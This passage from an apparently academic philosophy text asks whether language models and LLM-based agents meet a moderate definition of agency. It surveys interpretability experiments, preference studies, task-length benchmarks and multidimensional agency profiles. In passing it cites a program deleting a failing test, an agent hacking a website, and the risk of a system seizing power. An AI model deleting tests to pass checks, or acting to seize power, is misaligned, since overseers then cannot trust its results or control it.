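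These beliefs and intentions can be implicit, so a speaker need not be able to put them into words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit belief as a set of internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things. They define an implicit intention as a connection from such a representation to behaviour. These definitions are very close to the moderate definition of agency, so the disagreement is largely about what is inside the models.

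They give several reasons for thinking that nothing suitable is there:

- The software that divides text into tokens merges letters that often occur together, such as "ee", and ignores which units carry meaning.
- The three letters of "bat" receive the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment.
- The network would process its vectors in the same way if they encoded amino acids or the brain activity of a fish.
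- Training only ever improves the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs would be about which tokens occur together.

The point about "bat" applies only to the network's input. Each layer of a transformer adjusts a token's vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "bat" soon has different vectors in sentences about caves and about cricket. If the point about the fish were sound, it would also show that people cannot see or hear, because a nerve cell in the brain cannot distinguish signals that began in an eye from those that began in an ear.

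The argument from training is more serious, but it rests on a confusion between what training rewards and what it produces. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, and it has produced animals that keep track of where water is. List cites a similar suggestion by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that beliefs might well help a system predict tokens.

A model might still act even if its outputs were meaningless. A chess program means nothing by moving its bishop, yet it meets the moderate definition. Meaning matters more for a language-model agent that writes itself a plan, because a meaningless plan would represent nothing. To meet the definition, the agent would then need representations inside the network, or the plan would have to count as a representation because of how the system uses it.

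### The role-play view

Others have held for several years that language models play parts. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object normally has one in mind, but a chatbot may answer as though it had chosen an object when it has not. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits its earlier answers, and if the user reruns that last step, it may name a different object that fits equally well.

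*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also calls the models simulators of discourse. It says they have rich internal representations but no unified beliefs or intentions, and recommends reserving words such as "belief" for carefully specified functional roles. The moderate definition is compatible with that advice because it specifies such a role. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) observes that if people produced similar replies, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative and believed their replies would achieve this. But he thinks that even a generous reading gives the models only a limited range of mental states.

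*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) is harsher, giving language models almost no chance of ever achieving, rather than just mimicking, something like the agency of organisms. It extends this judgement to every purely algorithmic system, including robots. However, it relies on the biological account of agency, which the moderate definition does not share.

### When an imitation is only an imitation

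Suppose an actor is playing a safecracker. He turns the dial and puts his ear to the door, but he isn't trying to open the safe. If the door swung open too early, he would probably push it shut and go on turning the dial. An apprentice who copies a master locksmith is also imitating someone, but he is trying to open the safe. If the lock is unfamiliar, he tries whatever he thinks will open it.

A system therefore merely imitates goal pursuit if it follows the usual pattern of goal-seeking behaviour even where that pattern no longer serves the goal. Testing for this requires situations in which the usual action is not the effective one. An engineer could give a code-repairing program a project in which the command "test" erases files and the command "clean" runs the tests. In nearly all the code that people have written, "test" runs the tests. If the program kept using "test" after the results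 showed that it erased files, that would suggest mere copying.

A defender of the role-play view might reply that a program that switched commands would only be imitating an adaptable programmer. But to imitate such a programmer in any project, however strange, the program would have to work out what each command did and which one served the goal. Nobody could store the answers in advance, for the same reason nobody could build Block's machine. A program that works this out, even as part of an imitation, has the representations and goal-guided choices that the moderate definition requires.

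John Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. That is true of storms, but a computer that simulates addition does add. Choosing an action for its consequences seems more like addition than like a storm in this respect. When a program's output is sent to a real computer, it also changes real files.

A better defence compares the model to a novelist, who can work out what her detective would do next without wanting to catch the murderer herself. Perhaps a language model likewise represents a character's goals and has none of its own. But suppose every decision the novelist wrote for the detective took effect at once in a real city, and she received reports from the city. The detective's goal would then guide real events through her, even if she never adopted it. The whole system would have a goal that she did not, so it would matter which of the two we called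 an agent.

### Evidence of representations

A language model may answer the same question differently for different users, or change its answer when the user rewords the question. Some critics infer from this inconsistency that the models have no beliefs. In reply, List argues that training only for accurate prediction could still produce, as a by-product, internal states that play the role of beliefs. He agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann that whether models have such states is largely an empirical question.

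This reply shows that inconsistency does not settle the question, but it doesn't explain the inconsistency. Part of the explanation is the random choice of tokens. If the network gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, engineers can sharpen or flatten the choice with a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.1 as the capital of Australia. At a temperature of 1, one answer in ten is wrong. At 0.7, close to the values Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention as working best, about one in 24 is wrong, and as the temperature approaches 0, the errors disappear. The network does the same computation each time, and inconsistency of this kind arises only afterwards, so it is not evidence for or against the network having a stable representation of which city is the capital.

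Other inconsistencies are more troubling. Once the model has written "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, later tokens depend on it, and the model may defend the mistake. Rewording the question can also put the network into a different internal state. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, and they warn against a "performance-existence fallacy", roughly, inferring from a poor performance that a capacity doesn't exist. They are right that a few failures prove little, but someone who named a different capital every time we asked would not believe any of the answers.

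Researchers have therefore looked inside the networks. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), whose work List cites, found representations of space and time that were robust to changes in the prompt and took the same form for cities and landmarks, as well as individual neurons that encoded spatial coordinates. This is good evidence against the idea that every change of wording produces a wholly new internal state. But an internal state could vary with a city's location without affecting anything the model does.

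Kenneth Li and colleagues went further in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small transformer on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A classifier could still read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7% for one version of the network. The researchers then altered that activity to change the colour of a disc in the represented position. The network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board, so they were now based on a false representation of the game. This is much like the bottle-lifting robot closing its gripper on empty air, and it meets List's requirement that the state make a difference to the behaviour.

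In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic carried out similar interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, internal features representing Texas became active. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. In rhyming couplets, the model represented a possible last word for the second line before writing that line. The researchers inserted a different word in 25 poems, and in 70% of them the line ended with that word. Since the rest of the line had to lead up to the last word, this looks like a very small case of choosing steps for the sake of a result.

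The researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object more generally that techniques for matching internal states to beliefs or desires are too fragile to work without evidence from behaviour. This objection counts heavily against studies that only find a correlation, but less against the interventions, because those link an internal state to what the model then does.

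Asking the model about its own states is no substitute. In another study, Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's activity and checked whether the model could report them. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes the results as showing limited and highly unreliable introspective awareness.

### Evidence of preferences

Representations are only half of what the moderate definition requires. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models also have coherent preferences. They repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they preferred, in both orders, using several hundred described outcomes. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, and predicts the choices as

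$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 92% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

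*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that predicts the next word is bound to have some intransitive preferences when prompted to choose between actions, and that others can exploit it. If a system prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap and return it to the drink it started with. This result is compatible with the previous one, though they seem to conflict, because a system can have intransitive preferences even if they are rare. The moderate definition doesn't require ideal rationality either, which human beings also lack. Shea more reasonably requires a system's goals to be stable enough that it doesn't keep undoing its own work.

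The survey answers are harder to interpret. A model that must choose between two outcomes has no way to indicate indifference. More importantly, the novelist could fill in a questionnaire for her detective with perfect consistency without revealing what she herself wants. Preferences count as goals under the moderate definition only if they guide what a system does, and a survey mostly measures how the system answers questions.

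### Evidence of goal pursuit, and the length of tasks

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, looked at performance on tasks instead. They gave models problems with toy blocks, such as measuring the blocks with an inaccurate instrument and using the results to build a tower. They first tested each skill that a problem required separately. They used the results to estimate how well a model would do if it used its skills fully, then compared that estimate with its actual performance. Suppose a model could build a 20-centimetre tower by using its skills fully and a 10-centimetre tower by choosing at random. If it actually built a 16-centimetre tower, it would have achieved 60% of the possible improvement over random choices.

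Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. A low score may reflect a failure to combine skills rather than a problem with the model's goal. Still, the consistency suggests that the tests measured more than luck. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate questions. They consider the evidence about dispositions to act suggestive but not decisive.

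Completing long tasks looks like stronger evidence of action. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, lists horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

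These hours measure how long the work would take a person, not how long the system pursues anything. Multiplying two numbers of a thousand digits would take a person many hours, but doing it instantly would not make a calculator program more of an agent than a cat that stalks a pigeon for two minutes.

Success on a long task does tell us something if the task requires many steps. Suppose a repair takes 500 steps, and the program does each correctly 99% of the time. If it never corrected an error, it would complete the repair with a probability of only

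$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

A program that didn't correct its errors could make a mistake only about once in 720 steps if it were to succeed at such repairs half the time. A program that often completes them must therefore either be extremely reliable or notice its errors and recover from them. Recovery would be good evidence that a goal is guiding the program, but we can't tell from the length of the task whether it happened. We would have to watch what the program does after a mistake, preferably one for which its training offered no standard remedy.

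### Which thing would be the agent

The programs that complete these long tasks are more than language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", the code that writes prompts, calls tools, keeps records and runs the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person's help. Anyone who says that the system acts therefore has to specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with its harness.

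David Chalmers discusses several candidates for what we talk to in a conversation with a language model. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists them as the model, a hardware instance, a virtual instance and a thread, which is a conversation together with its memory. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers virtual entities bound to threads. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him describe how we can interpret their behaviour without deciding whether the beliefs are real.

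The trained model is the least plausible candidate for a code-repairing agent. It is a large collection of fixed numbers, and thousands of people may be using it at any moment to fix bugs, plan weddings and write poems. It does not have the goal of fixing this bug. A single running copy is a better candidate, but a conversation may pass through several machines, each processing many other conversations at the same time. If the service moved the repair to another machine halfway through, nobody would say that a new agent had taken over.

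The character that the model presents, such as a helpful assistant with a name, lasts longer. It may even seem to have the relevant goal, but on its own it is only a pattern in the text. Calling it the agent makes sense if the pattern and the machinery that produces it together control what happens next, but then we are talking about more than the character.

One way to choose between the candidates is to change them separately. If an engineer replaces the model in the middle of a repair but keeps the harness, files and notes, the new model can usually read the notes and continue. If she keeps the model but erases the task and the notes, the repair stops. The goal therefore seems to belong to the whole system as it exists during the task. List similarly attributes free will to the complete AI system rather than the physical computer, just as he attributes a person's free will to the person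 rather than her brain.

The whole system need not include the user. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier argued that a language model and its user together form a collaborative agent, because the model wrote nothing without a prompt and the user had to judge whether the result made sense. This is plausible when the user and the model revise a letter together line by line, but less so when the harness prompts the model and failed tests show what needs fixing while the user is asleep.

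Fenoglio would reject all these candidates. On his view, human readers project agency onto the machine, because only people interpret its outputs, judge them correct or incorrect, and answer for the consequences. He adds that no evidence from behaviour could change this, since the machine lacks a position in a social practice, not an ability. That may be a good account of who can make a promise, but it does not explain a deleted file, which is gone whether or not anyone interprets the deletion.

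### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi has suggested that we should stop looking for minds in these systems but still call them agents. Van Lier quotes his claim that we have decoupled successful action "from the need to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". Barandiaran takes the opposite view, describing current AI systems as intelligence without agency.

The two philosophers can describe the same machines in opposite ways because they mean different things by "agency". Barandiaran requires an agent to maintain itself, while Floridi uses a much broader definition. Van Lier objects that the definition Floridi gave with Sanders would count an earthquake as an agent, but that definition requires adaptability, which excludes earthquakes just as it excludes avalanches.

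Under the moderate definition, Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence works only for some kinds of intelligence. An agent must represent its situation and use that representation to choose what to do, which many people would call a modest form of intelligence. It doesn't have to understand a poem or reflect on its life. If language models did not represent their situation and choose what to do on that basis, they would not be agents at all, so they could not be "intelligence-free agents."

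### Whether belief requires consciousness

Someone might accept the evidence about internal states and still deny that any of those states are beliefs, because the models are not conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) responds by distinguishing mental states by how much a system needs in order to have them. It argues that our ordinary practice of attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires gives us some reason to attribute them to language models, though further evidence could defeat that reason. It recommends more caution about attributing consciousness.

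Human beliefs do not have to be conscious all the time. A woman under anaesthetic still believes her sister lives in Lisbon. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also note that people often describe implicit attitudes as inaccessible to consciousness, so their case against language models does not depend on the models' lack of experience. A defender of the consciousness requirement can reply that only a being *capable* of consciousness has beliefs, but would then need to explain why that capacity matters.

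One answer is that consciousness determines what a belief is about. A network's activity can be interpreted in many ways, and the numbers alone do not seem to determine which interpretation is correct. On this view, a conscious thought about Lisbon is about Lisbon because of what it is like to think it. The Othello network gives this answer some support, because it had never encountered a board, and its internal state might have represented either an Othello position or an abstract pattern of 64 items, each with three possible values. But it also gives a reason to doubt the answer, since the researchers could not have used most other interpretations to work out which internal change would produce which change in the predicted moves.

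A repair program has more contact with the things it represents, since it can open a file, alter it and check whether the test passes. This further narrows the possible interpretations of its representations. Anyone who reserves the word "belief" for conscious beings can say instead that the program has representations. Under either term, if the program has wrongly recorded that a bug is in a certain file, that record can explain why it edits the file.

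## Degrees and profiles of agency in place of a single line

The habitual lever system, the self-correcting thermostat and the language-model agent are all hard to classify because each meets some conditions of agency more clearly than others. Several writers conclude that "Is it an agent?" is a poor question and would instead ask in what respects a system is an agent, and to what degree. The answer would be a profile that rates the system on several dimensions, much as a doctor describes a patient's health by blood pressure, weight and eyesight.

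### Dung's five dimensions

Dung rates systems on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system has a low level of goal-directedness if it seeks out or maintains certain states in many situations, despite disturbances, so that ascribing goals to it helps us predict its behavior. Every living thing qualifies, including bacteria. A high level requires goal-directed control, which the lever system with a model has and the habitual one lacks.

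A system has a little autonomy if it can start a behavior without anyone triggering it. Animals can do this, but televisions and chatbots that wait for a prompt can't. High autonomy also requires the system to rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer or genes supplied. Dung counts cats as highly autonomous because they behave in varied ways and acquire new preferences during their lives.

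Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A system has none if it only gives information to a person who then acts. It has a little if it controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises and corrects it, and a lot if it acts successfully on the physical world with no help or monitoring. Dung accepts the uncomfortable consequence that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have diminished agency, though they rate high on the other four dimensions.

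Planning starts with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. For example, a system might go through a door that brings no reward itself because of what is in the next room. Systems rate higher on planning if their plans stay coherent over longer periods. Intentionality is acting for reasons. Humans have it, and Dung thinks intelligent animals may have a little. The highest level requires an agent to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

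Dung treats goal-directedness as the most basic dimension. A robot that moved at random might start moving or knock over a vase without anyone's help, but it would not be pursuing a goal. He therefore holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness rates zero on every dimension and is not an agent. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another.

### Other lists, and where the moderate definition falls on them

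Chai and Railton list seven capacities:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, one's own state and the behaviours available.
2. Goal-directedness: having goals and directing resources at them.
3. Expectation: combining the first two to give each available behaviour an expected value.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis or another.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time.
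6. Learning: revising expectations when things turn out differently.
7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton give two examples of agents with low profiles of agency. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor itself on a coral reef. A "smart" robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by wandering around it, starts up now and then to check for dust, and turns itself on or off accordingly. They see little reason to deny either some claim to be an agent. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but it would not be using anything it detected to get somewhere.

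*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) aims to anticipate the damage that such systems might do. It names four features that tend to increase a system's agency and deliberately avoids a yes-or-no definition. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions far ahead.

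Chan and colleagues use a literature review to show how systems differ in agency. Someone using a search engine has to type in queries, read the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but say they do not have agency.

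Jeff Sebo's three levels of agency (minimal, intentional and rational) are more like a ladder than a profile. According to Facal, minimal agency consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Each higher level includes the one below it, so a system cannot be strong in reflection while lacking goals.

All four lists include goal-directedness and in some way connect agency with acting independently of other people. All except Sebo's include planning. They differ most over what must be inside the system. Chai and Railton put representation first, whereas Chan and colleagues do not mention it and ask only that a system act *as if* it had an objective.

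The moderate definition requires the first four of Chai and Railton's capacities, if acting because of a goal means working out which act would serve it. It doesn't require learning, and it requires only enough autonomy for the system's own states to produce its behaviour. On Dung's dimensions, it requires high goal-directedness, some efficacy and little else. In Sebo's scheme, it falls at the intentional level or just below, depending on whether a machine's representations and goals count as beliefs and desires.

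The four features listed by Chan and colleagues do not explicitly require a system to represent its goals. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up each reply in a vast table, could act as if it had an objective throughout a long conversation. If someone connected it to a bank account, it could also move money with no human in between. It might then rate well on all four features without representing anything it was trying to achieve. This is not a serious fault in a list meant for anticipating harm, since the machine could cause the same loss whether or not it represented a goal.

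### Five profiles compared

The table applies Dung's dimensions to five cases. He rates some of them himself, and the other ratings are estimates based on his definitions.

| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | High | High | High | High | High |
| Cat | Probably high | High | High | Low | None or low |
| Hand-written chess program | High | None | Low | Unclear | None |
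| Language model without tools | Low | None | None | Low | Doubtful |
| Language-model agent | Low to high | Low | Low to high | Low to high | Doubtful |

The cat's rating for goal-directedness is inferred from rats, which stopped pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Dung himself uses the chess program as an example of minimal goal-directedness. But a traditional chess program chooses moves much as the lever system with a model chooses levers, so it seems to meet his standard for high goal-directedness.

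The chess program's rating for planning is less clear. The program may give up its queen because this leads to checkmate eight moves later, which looks like planning, but Dung counts sensitivity to instrumental value only if the system can learn it. A program whose designers wrote every rule by hand might therefore rate zero, while one that learned to play would not. One could reply that the designers did not build in the connection between the sacrifice and checkmate, because the program finds it by searching. If this reply fails, the dimension partly measures a system's history.

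Dung says that we can best predict large language models by ascribing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. He denies them even minimal autonomy and efficacy, because they act only when prompted and produce only text. However, he restricts the efficacy rating to unaugmented models. When a harness carries out a model's commands, the resulting agent can delete files or buy a plane ticket, so it has more efficacy even though the underlying network is the same. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) draws the same contrast. Chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their outputs, for instance by running malicious code, whereas an agent can hack a website directly.

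The agent's efficacy also depends on supervision. It is low when an engineer approves every command and much higher when the agent books trips with no one supervising it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the profile of a single underlying model may vary greatly with its tools and environment. A profile therefore describes a model in a particular setting.

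Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They get a system's efficacy from how much control it has and what kind of environment it operates in. The levels in their matrix fit a simple sum,

$$E = i + e$$

where $i$ is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and $e$ is 0, 1 or 2 for a simulated environment, one that the system can affect only through people, or a physical one. A system that can only observe gets 0 in any environment.

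This changes the order of some systems. A chatbot whose users follow its advice presumably has a constrained impact through people, so it would get $1 + 1 = 2$, while a program with a constrained impact inside a video game would get $1 + 0 = 1$. Dung ranks the program higher because he gives it a little efficacy and the chatbot none. The sum also gives the same score to a robot with a constrained impact on the physical world ($1 + 2$) and a program with comprehensive control of a simulated one ($3 + 0$). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the weightings may need adjusting.

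Dung avoids such weightings by not adding the dimensions together. One system has more agency than another overall only if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the adult human has more agency than the other four, and a language-model agent has more than the same model without tools. But neither the cat nor a language-model agent that carries a plan through hundreds of steps has more agency overall, because the cat has more autonomy and the agent is better at planning.

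The rule often gives no verdict. Three grades on five dimensions allow $3^5 = 243$ profiles. If we pick two at random, the chance that one rates at least as high as the other throughout is

$$2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5 = \tfrac{63}{243} \approx 0.26$$

Real ratings presumably tend to rise together, so comparisons should succeed more often than this, but they still won't produce a ranking of all agents.

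### What happens to the thermostat

Dung does not discuss thermostats, but they do fairly well under his definitions. A thermostat keeps a room near a certain temperature even when someone opens a window, so it arguably has minimal goal-directedness. It also switches the heating on by itself and warms the room without anyone's help, which gives it some autonomy and quite a lot of efficacy, more of each than a chatbot has.

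This result is harmless, because the thermostat scores zero for planning and acting for reasons in the same profile. The permissiveness objection depends on the feeling that calling a thermostat an agent groups it with people. A profile removes most of that suggestion, so a critic who says that thermostats are obviously not agents may find little to disagree with.

The yes-or-no question remains, though. Dung still has to determine whether a system is minimally goal-directed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise say that something is not an agent if it pursues no goal or cannot influence its environment. The thermostat is still a borderline case by Dung's criterion.

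Rules need thresholds as well. Suppose a law requires companies to log everything their AI agents do. A thermostat maker couldn't tell from its product's profile whether the law applies until somebody decides which ratings matter. A better law would specify the relevant ability, for example by covering any system that can spend money or delete data without a person's approval. Regulators would still have to set thresholds, such as a minimum amount of money, but it is easier to check whether a person approves each payment than whether a program is "really" an agent.

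Such lines are common in law. Fourie notes that children can hold rights and duties but generally lack the competence to make contracts. Children mature gradually, yet many legal systems let them make most contracts from a particular birthday. Fourie also objects that profiles leave open whether a system's agency is moral or legal. Two programs with identical ratings could differ in legal standing because a legislature had given it to only one.

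Moral claims need different thresholds of agency. Some philosophers think that a form of agency is enough, even without consciousness, for a being to matter morally for its own sake. Dung denies that minimal goal-directedness is enough. If it were, we might owe something to thermostats. He mentions the suggestion that a being's interests matter if it can reflect on them and endorse them. He considers autonomy, efficacy and planning more clearly relevant than reflection to the danger that a system might seize power. If a system depends on people to start it or to carry out its plans, they can stop helping once they notice what it is doing.

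At the Montreal symposium, Sebo and Dominic Martin recommended starting with the moral or practical question and then asking which capacities bear on it. This is sensible advice about laws and obligations, but it is less useful for explaining something that has already happened, such as a program deleting a failing test.

The moderate definition draws its line for this explanatory purpose. Chai and Railton give a reason to think the line is not arbitrary. They describe their seven capacities as a "functional kind", meaning that the capacities work together to let a system do things it otherwise couldn't. For example, a map and a destination are each of little use alone, but together they can help a system find a route. They also suggest that clusters of profiles might correspond to types of agent. If systems cluster in this way, it makes sense to have a word for those that combine representations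 with goals, even if some cases fall between clusters.

### Who chooses the dimensions

There is no agreed list of the dimensions of agency. A healthy adult human rates high on all five of Dung's, but someone who started with other examples might have chosen different ones. A biologist might add self-maintenance, on which a bacterium would rate high and a language-model agent would rate zero. An engineer might add the number of tasks a system can pursue at once, on which people would rate low. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collected the attributes of agentic AI from 21 scholarly works. One attribute, "temporal coherence", was named in only one recent paper, though it concerns memory, which other authors discussed under different headings.

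Dung defends his choice partly as useful and partly as consistent with how scientists and philosophers already use the word. But philosophers developed that use largely by thinking about human action, so following it brings back some of the human model. Intentionality is the clearest example, because its highest level describes what reflective adults do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave intentionality out and do not require mental states like those of people. Yet they suggest, as one way to measure the complexity of a system's goals, comparing the length of its tasks with the effort that people typically need. This uses people as a unit of measurement, which matters less than requiring systems to resemble them, because a system can plan far ahead without planning as people do.

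### Agency as a social relation

Timaite and Castelle reject the idea of rating a system's agency. They think agency is a status that people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, in social interaction, so it can vary with the observer and the setting. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's remark that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". They therefore consider it nonsensical for Chan and colleagues to describe the agency of algorithms as increasing.

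As evidence, they cite an experiment in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not. They also cite languages such as Samoan, which can mark a person who throws a rock differently from a person who falls. These markings give anthropologists clues about whom speakers regard as agents, and in what situations.

Timaite and Castelle take their own account of agency from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. It has two parts, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to accomplish something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others evaluate the behaviour and that it comes with rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle ask whether we would blame an AI agent for a failure, or give it a present and expect one in return. If the idea seems absurd, they think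 the machine lacks agency in the relational sense. Like Tollon's ascriptive view, this makes agency inseparable from holding others to account. Timaite and Castelle suspect companies like to call their products agents because it may help them shift blame onto a neural network.

Timaite and Castelle are right that accountability is a relation between people, but it doesn't follow that agency is. They mention that California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate. The permission was a social status that the state could end by decision, but ending it did not change whether the cars could detect a pedestrian and brake. A regulator considering whether to restore the permission would need to know whether they could. Attributions of agency can likewise be right or wrong about what a system does. Dung sets aside research on when people treat machines as agents, because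 superficial features, such as a machine's appearance, strongly influence these attributions.

The first half of their account also consists of capacities. When they report that language models lack flexibility, they describe the models, not anyone's attitude to them. They could reply that these capacities often belong to a combination of people and machines, such as a driver with a partly automated car. The moderate definition is compatible with this because it doesn't require an agent's boundaries to match those of a machine.

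Timaite and Castelle's view fits solitary action badly. When a baby alone in her cot reaches for a toy, nobody is there to evaluate the reach, and nobody would expect her to justify it or to return a present. Timaite and Castelle could say that her parents would treat her as an agent if they were watching, but her parents would be responding to what she was already doing.

Their worry about blame is reasonable, and Chan and colleagues share it. They insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility from people, and compare the people behind it to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also think that refusing to speak of machine agency is risky, because people who are certain that no machine can have agency may fail to notice when they are giving up their own agency to a machine.
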